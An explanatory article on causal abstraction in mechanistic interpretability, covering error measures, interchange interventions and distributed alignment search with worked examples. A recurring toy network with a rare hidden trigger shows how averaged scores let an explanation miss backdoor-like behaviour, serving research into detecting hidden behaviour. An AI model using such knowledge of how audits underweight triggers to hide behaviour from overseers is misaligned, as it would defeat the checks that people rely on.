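# Measuring how far an explanation of a neural network may depart from the network

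## What it means for an explanation of a network to be approximate

A neural network is a program that computes its outputs through many simple arithmetic steps. Its numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone who has the weights can list every step, but the list explains little because a large network performs billions of steps for a single output, and few of the intermediate numbers correspond to anything people have a word for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, therefore look for a shorter explanation. By this they mean a simpler model that computes in the same way as the network, together with a statement of which parts of the two correspond.

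Almost every explanation of a network is wrong in some cases. It may give the wrong output on a few inputs, or match the network on every ordinary input but fail when someone changes a value inside the network. The size of the error matters to anyone who wants to rely on the explanation, for example to look for hidden behaviour before a network goes into use. Measuring this error requires a way to describe both the network and the explanation, a way to experiment on them, and a rule for translating between them.

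### Networks, explanations and interventions

One can draw a network as a graph in which each node holds an input, an intermediate result or an output. Arrows lead from each value to the values that depend on it, and a rule at each non-input node computes its value from the values pointing to it. Running the network means filling in the inputs and working forward along the arrows. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats such a graph as a causal model, in which an arrow means that some change to the value at its tail would change the value at its head. An explanation is a graph of the same kind with fewer nodes.

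A network's inputs and outputs alone rarely show which explanation of it is right. In an introduction for general readers, the Stanford AI Lab describes a small network that adds three numbers without error. The network might add the first two numbers and then the third, start with the last two, or never form a partial sum. The totals are the same in every case. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes the computation the network performs, so at most one of these explanations can be fully faithful.

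Interventions can separate them. An intervention sets one of a model's internal values by hand and lets the rest of the computation run. One explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, this gives a partial sum of 4 and a total of 9. Setting the partial sum to 9 changes the total to 14. If the network works this way, some part of it holds the partial sum, and putting that part into the state that stands for 9 should make the network output 14 as well. An output of 14 is evidence for the explanation. Any other output is a leak, meaning a disagreement between the explanation's prediction and the network's behavior for stated inputs and interventions.

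The experiment presupposes that someone knows which part holds the partial sum and which of its states stands for 9. The abstraction map supplies this knowledge. It assigns parts of the network to variables of the explanation and translates the states of those parts into values of those variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a case small enough to check by hand. Their network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Their explanation is a circuit of three logic gates:

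- Gate B₁ gives 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- Gate B₂ does the same for inputs 3 and 4.
- Gate C gives 1 if B₁ and B₂ have the same value, and 0 otherwise.

Two units of the first hidden layer take equal values exactly when inputs 1 and 2 are equal. The map for B₁ compares these two units and gives 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. The map for B₂ compares the other two units of that layer in the same way. The map for gate C gives 1 if the network's output is 0 or less, and 0 if the output is positive. These maps discard much detail. For example, the value of B₁ doesn't depend on which of its two units is larger or by how much.

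The second hidden layer corresponds to no gate. Its units carry out the step from B₁ and B₂ to C, so the explanation represents them with an arrow. Many explanations instead leave parts out because the modeller believes they don't influence the behaviour in question. These unmapped parts often cause leaks. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) points out that declaring a part irrelevant is a strong empirical claim, and that most existing versions of causal abstraction don't test the modeller's choice of relevant parts.

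### The consistency condition

To find a network's next state in the explanation's terms, one can either run the network for a step and translate the result, or translate the current state and run the explanation for a step. The explanation is consistent with the network if both methods always give the same answer.

```
explanation:   state  ---- explanation's step ---->  next state
                 ^                                       ^
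                 | translate                             | translate
                 |                                       |
network:       state  ------ network's step ------>  next state
```

The condition is that *A*(*f*(*m*)) = *f′*(*A*(*m*)) for every state *m* of the network, where *f* is the network's step, *A* is the abstraction map and *f′* is the explanation's step. When this holds, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes.

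The same diagram covers interventions. One route intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome, while the other translates the intervention and runs the explanation under it. In the three-gate example, suppose all four inputs are 0, so every gate gives 1. Forcing B₂ to 0 then changes C to 0. The matching intervention on the network gives unequal values to the two units behind B₂. This raises the network's output above 0, which the map translates as C = 0, so the routes agree. An explanation is exact if the routes agree for every intervention its map can translate, meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of each one in its own terms.

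Few explanations of real networks come close to matching the network exactly. In *Research agenda* (2023), the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner planned a general theory of simplified descriptions of computations, centred on a commutative diagram. He represented a computation as a set of memory states and a function that carries out one step, and an abstraction as a function from memory states to a set of abstract states. The abstract states have their own step, and the diagram commutes if abstracting and then taking that step gives the same result as taking the original step and then abstracting. Jenner wrote that in practice most abstractions would not commute exactly and "will be leaky", so a full theory would have to define approximate consistency. He expected this to require a probability distribution over inputs or memory states, and an abstract step that returns probabilities rather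 than a single next state. Once a description has discarded some of what determines the next state, it can at best give probabilities for that state.

Jenner also noted that the diagram pairs steps one to one, although several steps of a computation often correspond to a single step of the simpler description. The three-gate circuit is an example, because the network needs two layers to compute gate C. He thought moderate extensions of the framework could deal with both problems.

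A reader objected in the comments to reserving the word "abstraction" for diagrams that commute and calling everything else "approximate abstraction". The reader granted that exact abstractions have pleasant mathematical properties, but argued that they solve few problems that anyone has. The reader thought that abstractions almost always leak, so the trouble that leaks cause should be central to the subject. The reader gave a safety result that depends on exact commutation a 20% chance of being useful, and guessed that it would leave 90% of the work undone.

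Jenner also expected practically every abstraction that people use on neural networks to leak. He still defended starting with the exact case, because many difficulties, such as finding consistent abstractions efficiently, arise there too and might have solutions that carry over. He conceded that leaks could be the key issue, for instance if errors accumulate from step to step and grow very large. His work soon moved towards mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs for which a model produces its output differently than it does for trusted inputs. In *ejenner's shortform*, a page of short notes, he later counted purely conceptual work without collaborators or good mentorship among his research mistakes, though he did not name the agenda.

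Starting with the exact case is defensible as a research strategy, but less so for measurement. Exact consistency only defines the zero point of a scale. It does not determine which of two inexact explanations is better, or how much departure from the network is acceptable for a given use. Since nearly every explanation in practice is inexact, how one measures the departure matters more than where zero lies.

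### Explanations that are consistent and useless

An explanation can have zero error, and so be perfectly consistent with the network, without explaining anything. Jenner gives two examples. The first uses the entire network as its own explanation, with a map that changes nothing, so the diagram commutes by definition. The second has a single state, to which the map sends every state of the network. It predicts only that this state will follow itself, which is always true.

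To rule these out, Jenner added two demands. The explanation should be as small as possible, by some measure of size or complexity, which excludes the full copy. It should also predict the aspects of the output that someone cares about, which excludes the single state. He thought these demands, together with consistency, might be enough, but admitted that they were vague, that much of the difficulty lay in making them precise, and that further criteria might be needed to capture the structure of a computation.

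An explanation can meet all three conditions and still reveal no mechanism if the abstraction map does all the computing. Such a map takes any state of the network, finishes the network's computation from there, and returns the final output. The explanation then holds the final output from the start and never has to change it. The diagram commutes, the output is always correct, and the explanation is tiny because it stores only the output. A simplicity requirement must therefore apply to the map as well as to the explanation.

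Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under fairly weak assumptions, one can match any network perfectly to any algorithm if the map may be arbitrarily complicated. Méloux and colleagues accordingly treat a consistency score as a judgement on a network, an explanation and a map together, and leave other criteria to determine whether the explanation is simple enough or at the right level. In practice, one therefore cannot compare error scores across explanations of very different size, since one explanation may have a lower error only because its author kept more of the network.

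### Four choices behind every error score

Consistency as defined so far is, in the words of Geiger and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction*, an "all-or-nothing" notion. They turn it into a number as follows. Draw an intervention at random from some distribution. Run the network under it and translate the result. Translate the intervention and run the explanation under that. Measure how far apart the two results are, then repeat for many interventions and summarise. In symbols,

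error = Agg over *i* ~ *P* of *D*( *A*(network under *i*), explanation under *A*(*i*) )

where *P* is the distribution of interventions, *D* is a distance and Agg is a summary such as the average. Feeding the network an input counts as an intervention on its input nodes, so *P* covers ordinary inputs too. Méloux and colleagues use nearly the same formula and also specify the set of variables at which the comparison takes place. Anyone who computes an error score thus has to decide where to compare the two models, with what distance, over which inputs and interventions, and how to combine the results.

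How much depends on these decisions is visible even in grade-school arithmetic. Geiger and colleagues consider a model that adds two whole numbers and a coarser model that adds only multiples of ten. To translate, round down to the nearest ten. The sum 17 + 25 is 42, which translates as 40, but the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. An error of this kind occurs exactly when the final digits add up to ten or more. That is the case for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, and the error is then always 10. With all final digits equally likely, the average error is 4.5. Other choices lead to other scores for the same pair of models:

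| Where the models meet | Distance | Inputs | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Absolute difference | All final digits equally likely | Average | 4.5 |
| Sum | 1 if different, 0 if equal | All final digits equally likely | Average | 0.45 |
| Sum | Absolute difference | All final digits equally likely | Maximum | 10 |
| Sum | Absolute difference | Only numbers ending in 0 to 4 | Average | 0 |
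| The two numbers to be added | Absolute difference | All final digits equally likely | Average | 0 |

None of these scores is a miscalculation. Each is the right answer to a different question about the coarse model.

A measure can detect only disagreements that affect the values it compares. Many measures compare only final outputs, so they miss cases where the explanation and the network differ at an intermediate variable but a later step cancels the difference. Comparing intermediate variables as well is a stricter test, but only of the parts of the network that the explanation has a variable for.

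The choice of distance matters little when the output is a single bit, which is either right or wrong. It matters more for a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next word. One measure might count how often the network and the explanation rank the same word highest, while another compares all the probabilities. If the explanation gives a word a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.6, both rank that word highest, so only the second measure reflects the difference.

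The choice of inputs and interventions probably matters most and is the easiest to overlook, because scores are often published without it. Sampling inputs at their natural frequency gives rare failures almost no weight. Interventions that force internal values into unusual states can expose failures that no ordinary input would trigger, but they may also penalise an explanation for situations that never arise. The score also depends on whether the interventions change unmapped parts of the network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single overall score with a method that divides the inputs into a region where the explanation holds up under interventions and a region where it does not, then looks for what distinguishes the two. Knowing that an explanation fails on one recognisable kind of input is more useful than knowing only that it is 95% accurate.

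The main ways to aggregate errors are to take their average or their maximum. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that uses the largest distance over all interventions. Méloux and colleagues prefer the average, which is easier to estimate from a sample. Both methods lose information. An average error of 0.001 can come from a negligible error on every input or a complete failure on one input in a thousand. The maximum can be the same whether an explanation fails once or all the time.

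### A network with a rare trigger

A very small example illustrates these differences and lets us compare the measures in use. The network takes three independent bits as input. Two of them, *a* and *b*, are fair coin flips, and the third, the trigger *t*, is 1 with probability 0.001. The network first computes *c* = *a* AND *b*, then outputs *c* OR *t*.

In the explanation, the output is *c*. Its abstraction map carries *a*, *b*, *c* and the output over unchanged. The trigger is unmapped, meaning that the explanation has no variable for it and so treats it as irrelevant.

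| *t* | *c* | Share of ordinary inputs | Network's output | Explanation's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.999 × 0.75 = 0.74925 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.999 × 0.25 = 0.24975 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025 | 1 | 1 |

The two models disagree only when the trigger is on and *c* is 0. On ordinary inputs this happens at a rate of 0.001 × 0.75 = 0.00075, or about once in 1,333 inputs. Both models compute *c* from *a* and *b* in the same way, so the disagreement comes entirely from the effect of *t* in the last step.

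This explanation is correct on 99.925% of inputs and simpler than the network, but it omits the trigger, the only condition under which the network's output does not depend on *a* or *b*. A user who wants to predict typical outputs has little reason to care about the trigger, while a user looking for hidden behaviour cares about almost nothing else. Existing measures give this explanation very different scores because they differ in where they compare the models, whether they ever switch the trigger on, and how they weigh a rare failure.

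## Distance between two causal models

The error formula has a longer history outside AI. Causality researchers wanted to know when a coarse model, such as the ideal gas law, correctly describes a system that a finer model describes molecule by molecule. They also wanted to measure the coarse model's error when it is only roughly right. Their definitions apply to neural networks too. Networks are easier to study in one respect because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can read and set every value inside them exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain.

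### Exact abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define exact abstraction through three maps from a detailed model to a simple one:

- The state map τ translates the detailed model's internal values. It is the abstraction map of the previous section.
- The intervention map ω translates interventions.
- The context map σ translates the outside influences on the model, which together make up its context. For a network, the context determines the inputs.

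The simple model is an exact abstraction if, for every context *u* and every allowed intervention *i*,

τ( detailed model under *u* and *i* ) = simple model under σ(*u*) and ω(*i*).

In one example, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run two advertisements. The simple model replaces the 99 votes with the totals of three groups of 33, and the overall count with a bit for which side won. Setting all 33 votes in a group translates into setting that group's total, but setting one person's vote has no counterpart in the simple model, because it neither fixes the group's total nor leaves it free to take every value.

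The intervention map therefore follows from the state map, and the modeller cannot choose it separately. An earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues allowed a separate choice, which Beckers and Halpern show is too permissive. They compare two models with two bits each. The first bit causes the second in one model, while the bits have separate causes in the other. If "set the first bit to 1" in one model may translate into "set both bits to 1" in the other, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, although only one contains the causal link.

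The modeller still chooses which interventions to allow, and that choice can determine whether an abstraction is exact. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, and simplify this to its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass corresponds to no intervention in the simple model, because every pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height. But changing the mass does change the energies, so the simple model gives wrong predictions. It becomes exact once the modeller disallows interventions on mass alone.

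### Maximum and average error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replace the equation with a distance *d* between states of the simple model:

error = min over σ, max over *u* and *i*, of *d*( τ(detailed model under *u* and *i*), simple model under σ(*u*) and ω(*i*) )

If the error is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction. An error of 0 means that the abstraction is exact. The formula uses the context map with the smallest error because Beckers and colleagues think this map plays no major role.

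They leave the choice of distance open, calling it "application-dependent". For example, a researcher who does not care whether a model predicts gender correctly may give that variable a weight of 0, while another may do the same with height.

A maximum can come from a situation that nobody will ever encounter, and Beckers and colleagues note that the whole point of an abstraction is often to exclude rare boundary cases. If the contexts have probabilities, they offer several alternatives:

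- Average the distance over contexts, then take the worst intervention.
- For each intervention, find the probability of an error of at least some size β, then take the worst intervention. This suits a user who worries about serious errors and can live with small ones.
- Average also over the different ways of carrying out an intervention on the simple model, according to how likely each one is.

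The last of these requires an intervention distribution. Setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes an even temperature far more likely. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) also uses an intervention distribution and shows that the choice of distribution affects the score. A model that replaces two kinds of cholesterol with their total may have a small error if people only change the total through a few similar diets, and a larger one if any diet is possible.

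The network with the rare trigger shows how much these summaries can differ. It outputs *c* OR *t*, where *c* = *a* AND *b*, and its explanation outputs *c*. Here the distance is 1 if the network's translated state differs anywhere from the explanation's state, and 0 otherwise.

| Allowed interventions | Summary over inputs | Summary over interventions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average | None needed | 0.00075 |
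| None | Maximum | None needed | 1 |
| On *a*, *b* and *c* | Average | Maximum | 0.001 |
| On *a*, *b*, *c* and *t* | Average | Maximum | 1 |

Without interventions, the average is the share of inputs with the trigger on and *c* equal to 0. The maximum is 1 because at least one such input exists, and it would still be 1 if the trigger were a million times rarer.

Forcing *c* to 0 raises the average slightly, to 0.001, because the two models then disagree whenever the trigger is on. The jump to 1 in the last row comes from interventions on the trigger. The trigger is unmapped, so setting it changes nothing in the explanation, as with the mass. Switching the trigger on and forcing *c* to 0 makes the network output 1 and the explanation 0 on every input. Leaving the trigger off the list of allowed interventions lowers the score from 1 to 0.001.

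Beckers and colleagues also prove a result that gives these errors a concrete meaning. Suppose the abstraction map assigns separate groups of network parts to separate variables of the explanation, possibly with some parts left over. Then every approximate explanation of the network is an exact explanation of another network with the same parts but different rules for computing their values. In the example, that other network outputs *c* and ignores *t*, so it has no trigger. The error measures how far the real network is from this one.

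### Other ways to complete the formula

Geiger and colleagues give a general error formula that covers most of these definitions. Taking the maximum, as Beckers and colleagues do, is one way to fill in the formula, and interchange intervention accuracy, the subject of the next section, is another. A modeller can add a cutoff to separate acceptable explanations from unacceptable ones, but the formula doesn't determine what the cutoff should be.

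Other researchers compare probability distributions instead of individual states. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. Suppose a fair coin flip decides which of two distributions an outcome comes from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the amount of information the outcome gives about the coin flip, and the distance is the square root of the divergence. The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and largest if they have no outcome in common.

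The error is the largest such distance over all interventions on the simple model's variables, or over those the modeller considers relevant. The method searches for the translation of values that minimises this error, and has been used to combine battery-manufacturing data from laboratories in France and the UK.

This worst case is over interventions only, and within each intervention every input still counts in proportion to its frequency. In the trigger example, the worst intervention is one that forces *c* to 0. The network then outputs 1 in one case out of 1,000 and the explanation never does, so the distance is only about 0.02. A reader who sees "worst-case error 0.02" could easily conclude that the explanation never fails badly, when it fails completely on a small share of inputs.

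*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) can expose this difference because it has separate summaries for interventions and for environments, which are different distributions of the outside influences. If one environment in the trigger example switches *t* on half the time, the average error there is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 even without interventions. Taking the maximum over environments would give 0.375 instead of 0.00075.

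A low error can also mean that a model has too little content to be wrong, as with Jenner's single-state explanation. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, start from a model of smoking and lung cancer. Simplifying it to a link between smoking and a health index gives an error of about 0.385, while reducing it to a single variable gives an error of 0. They therefore define further measures for different tasks. One translates an intervention into the simple model, translates the simple model's result back and compares it with the detailed model's result, so that detail the simple model cannot restore counts as an error.

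### Explanations simplified in stages

Simplifying a network usually takes more than one step. Geiger and colleagues show that any map from groups of network parts to variables of an explanation amounts to three operations: dropping some parts, merging each remaining group into a single variable, and merging values that the explanation doesn't distinguish. Someone who works in stages may want to compare each version only with the one before, which is smaller and easier to run than the original network. Whether the errors from each stage then limit the total error depends on the measure.

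Rischel and Weichwald show how badly this can go with a model of two air conditioners in a room. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature takes whole values from 1 to 100. In the original model *M*, the probability of temperature *n* is proportional to

- 1/*n*² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/*n*³ if only the first is at 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

The first simplification, *M′*, removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and *M″* then removes the influence of the first as well. Each keeps the remaining probabilities as close as possible to those of its predecessor. Now set both air conditioners to 100. The formulas give these predictions:

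| Model | Temperature depends on | Temperature above 1 | Temperature 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | Both air conditioners | 39% | 17% |
| *M′* | The first only | 17% | 3.5% |
| *M″* | Neither | 1.2% | 0.035% |

(Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01% where the table has 1.2%. This appears to be a slip, because their other figures agree with 1.2%.)

The first measure of the errors is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is commonly used to quantify how far one distribution is from a reference. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability in the reference. The divergence is 0.22 between *M* and *M′* and 0.39 between *M′* and *M″*. Between *M* and *M″* it is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the other two, 0.61.

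The excess comes from weighting the same change by different probabilities. The step from *M′* to *M″* makes temperatures of 4 or more about 100 times less likely, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. *M′* gives these temperatures a probability of only 3.5%, so they add about 0.035 × 4.6 = 0.16 to the error of that step. *M* gives them 17%, so the same change adds about 0.77 to the total error. Because the first simplification reduced the probability of high temperatures, the second could nearly eliminate them with little measured error. Rischel and Weichwald prove that two steps can each have an arbitrarily small divergence while the total is arbitrarily large.

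A trigger inside a network could disappear in the same way. If an early simplification makes its effects look rarer than they are, a later check against that simplified version will underweight them.

The Jensen-Shannon distance avoids the problem. For the air conditioners it gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 for both together, which is less than their sum of 0.42. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a simplification as the largest Jensen-Shannon distance over all interventions on the simple model, and prove that the error of two steps is never more than the sum of their errors. The proof needs two properties of the distance:

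- Going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.
- Passing two distributions through the same further step, such as a translation or the rest of a computation, never moves them further apart.

The divergence in the air-conditioner example lacks the first property, and a distance between individual states, such as the one Beckers and colleagues use, can lack the second. They find that the error bound depends on whether abstraction or approximation comes first. If an exact abstraction is followed by an approximation with error α, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound becomes *k*α, where *k* is the largest factor by which the abstraction map stretches any difference the approximation introduced.

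For neural networks, *k* can be very large. The three-gate explanation in the previous section translates a network output of 0 or less as 1 and a positive output as 0. If an approximation changes an output from −0.001 to 0.001, the output changes by 0.002 but its translation changes by 1, which is 500 times as much, so *k* is at least 500. Rischel and Weichwald note that the combined error between states is at most the sum of the individual errors if the maps never stretch distances, but a map with a threshold can always stretch them.

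Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for their Causal Abstraction Error (tested against other measures in a later section). They use total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their proof also requires that translating the test interventions for one stage yields those for the next. If the stages use unrelated tests, adding their scores does not give a bound.

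Even a valid bound on the total error weakens with every step. Ten steps with an error of 0.1 each allow a total of 1, the largest value that total variation can take, so the bound excludes nothing. The true total may be far smaller, but only a direct comparison with the network can establish that. This is always possible in principle, and researchers should compare the final explanation with the network directly.

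*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings many existing definitions of exact abstraction under a single equation, a general form of the consistency condition. It also proposes a stricter condition, component-level abstraction. Ordinary abstraction compares the results of interventions on whole models, whereas component-level abstraction also requires each mechanism of the simple model to match a specific arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. This could matter for explanations that people want to reuse piece by piece. Both conditions are exact, so they do not measure how far the simple model departs from the detailed one. Lorenz and Tull refer to Rischel and Weichwald for error bounds, and write that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

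### Who should choose the distance

Beckers and colleagues want the user to choose the distance because different users care about different errors. Rischel and Weichwald object that, to compare possible simplifications, the user would have to decide how important each high-level variable is just after inventing it, which is too early. They also argue that choosing a distance requires detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and that a user who knows this can instead test directly whether the model leads to good actions. For other users, they suggest a general measure that favours models useful for many tasks, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance.

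The objection about invented variables is strong for the intermediate steps of an explanation but weaker for the network's outputs, whose meaning doesn't depend on the explanation. A user can know that one wrong output is harmless and another dangerous before anyone has proposed an explanation.

Direct testing requires a suitable test, which the user may not have. Someone looking for hidden behaviour in a network knows the purpose of the explanation but has no examples of the behaviour to test it on. The Jensen-Shannon distance is not neutral either. It depends only on probabilities, so predicting a temperature of 2 instead of 1 counts as much as predicting 100 instead of 1. It also gives the explanation that omits the trigger an error of about 0.02, which is reasonable for predicting typical outputs but misleading for a search for triggers. A general measure is useful for building explanations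 in stages, when nobody yet knows all their uses, but Beckers and colleagues have the better case on how to decide whether a finished explanation is good enough.

*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) gives an example of a measure tied to a use. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among actions without knowing their average rewards. The paper restates a 2024 result by Zennaro and colleagues that moving to the simple model changes an action's expected reward by at most the sum of two errors of the abstraction. If this sum is 0.05, an action that leads another by more than 0.1 in the simple model must also be better in the detailed one, because each reward can shift by at most 0.05. A smaller lead does not guarantee which action is better. The tolerable error is therefore half the difference in reward that the user needs to detect.

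## Interchange intervention accuracy

A modeller could test many interventions, but most researchers who study neural networks use interchange interventions. These run the network on one input, the base, and replace an internal value with the value that the same part of the network takes on another input, the source. The procedure is also called activation patching.

### One swap, step by step

The network in the earlier example adds three numbers, and the explanation is that it begins by adding the first two. Suppose the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 2, 7, 4.

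1. Run the network on the source and record the state of the part that supposedly holds the partial sum.
2. Run the network on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded state, and let the rest of the computation run.
3. Do the same with the explanation. The source gives a partial sum of 2 + 7 = 9 and the base gives a third number of 5, so the total is 14.
4. Compare the two outputs. The swap succeeds if the network also gives 14.

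A swap requires knowing only which part of the network holds the partial sum, because running the network on the source input produces the right state. Setting the partial sum to 9 by hand would also require knowing which state represents 9.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the explanation give the same output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it for one variable of the explanation as

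accuracy = (1/*n*²) × Σ over all *b*, *s* of [ *A*(network on *b*, part set to its value on *s*) = explanation on *b*, variable set to its value on *s* ]

where *n* is the number of possible inputs, *b* is the base, *s* is the source and *A* translates the network's output. The square bracket counts as 1 if both sides are equal and as 0 otherwise. One minus this accuracy is the general error formula with a particular set of choices. The comparison takes place at the final output, the distance is 0 or 1, every pair of inputs counts equally, and the summary is an average. Large networks have far too many pairs to try them all, so researchers test a sample.

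Lorenz and Tull define an exact counterpart, interchange abstraction. It requires the explanation to be right whenever each of its variables takes a value that some input can produce, even if different variables take their values from different inputs.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows how wrong an explanation can be if nobody tests it with interventions. It compares 64 candidate explanations of networks that process pictures of handwritten digits. The paper proves that if an auditor picks an explanation using only a log of ordinary inputs and outputs, however long, the explanation will mispredict at least 36% of the interventions on some network consistent with that log. The auditor can avoid this by testing swaps until all the remaining candidates make the same predictions, provided the right explanation is among the 64.

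### A correct network with a score of 81.25%

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network computes the logical AND of two inputs *p* and *q*, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

- *h*₁ = 0.45*p* + 0.05*q*
- *h*₂ = 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*

The output is true if *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1. This sum is 1.05 when *p* and *q* are both true and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is correct on all four input combinations. The explanation stores *p* in one variable and *q* in another, then combines them with AND. Its map assigns *h*₁ to the first variable and *h*₂ to the second.

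Four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables this makes 32 swaps. Six of them fail, which gives a score of 26/32 = 81.25%. Writing TF for "*p* true, *q* false", the failures are:

| Unit swapped | Base | Source | *h*₁ + *h*₂ after the swap | Network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | TT | TF | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False | True |
| *h*₁ | FT | TT | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False | True |
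| *h*₁ | FT | TF | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False | True |
| *h*₂ | TT | FT | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | False | True |
| *h*₂ | TF | TT | 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00 | False | True |
| *h*₂ | TF | FT | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | False | True |

Each unit carries a trace of the other input, worth 0.05. Without these traces, the sum for two true inputs would be only 0.95, and both are needed to raise it above 1. A swap that combines values from different inputs can remove one or both traces. The network depends on the traces but the explanation omits them, so the leak is real even though no ordinary input reveals it.

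The score of 81.25% also sounds better than it is, because the explanation predicts "false" for 24 of the 32 swaps, and a network that always answered "false" would score 75%. This network gets only two of the eight swaps right when the explanation predicts "true". In those two, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.9 would raise the score to 100% without changing the output on any of the four inputs. Geiger and colleagues reach 100% through interchange intervention training, which performs a swap and then adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to the one the explanation predicts. In this example, one such adjustment is enough to reach 100%.

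### Learning where a variable lies

The AND example matches each variable with one unit, but trained networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use another AND network to show how this can make a correct explanation look wrong. Its hidden units are

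- *h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*
- *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

and the output is true if their sum is greater than 1.8. If one plots the inputs as points in a plane, the hidden layer turns the plane by 20 degrees. Now take FT as the base, TT as the source, and swap *h*₁. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" where the explanation predicts "true". In all, two of the 32 swaps fail, for a score of 93.75%.

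Turning the plane back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly *p* and *q*. If we swap these coordinates instead and then turn the plane forward again, every swap succeeds. Only the map has changed, not the network or the explanation.

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by training. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of rotated coordinates that may hold the variable. For each pair of inputs, the program rotates the layer's values, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and finishes the run. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to what the explanation predicts. The network and the explanation stay fixed.

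Geiger and colleagues tried this on the three-gate circuit's task, which is to take two pairs of objects and decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the learned rotation, the explanation that the first layer of a trained network computes both equalities scored 1.00. The best score from a search over groups of whole units was 0.60, and the group-based map closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. A rival explanation, that the layer only stores the first object, stayed near chance (0.5). These scores come from the same data used to fit the rotation.

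The second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The method found coordinates in one layer that perfectly matched a variable recording whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split those coordinates almost perfectly into one part for each word. The layer therefore stored the two words, but may not have computed how they relate. Copying both words from the source input also copies their relation, so the outputs match either way. In the equality network, the same check failed to recover the individual objects, which is good evidence that this network does store whether they are equal.

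*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable lies. That also requires assigning each variable its own block.

### Alpaca and what followed

The best-known early result on a larger model comes from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*. They studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and extended the method so that training also determines how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, which it did correctly 85% of the time. The researchers tested four explanations:

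| What the explanation stores | Best score | Approximate score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The interval as a whole | 0.72 | 0.60 |

They concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds. The last column provides a baseline for the others, since 0.70 is much less impressive when a random rotation already gives 0.60. A score can also exceed the model's accuracy on the task, as 0.90 does here, because some swaps turn a wrong answer into a right one.

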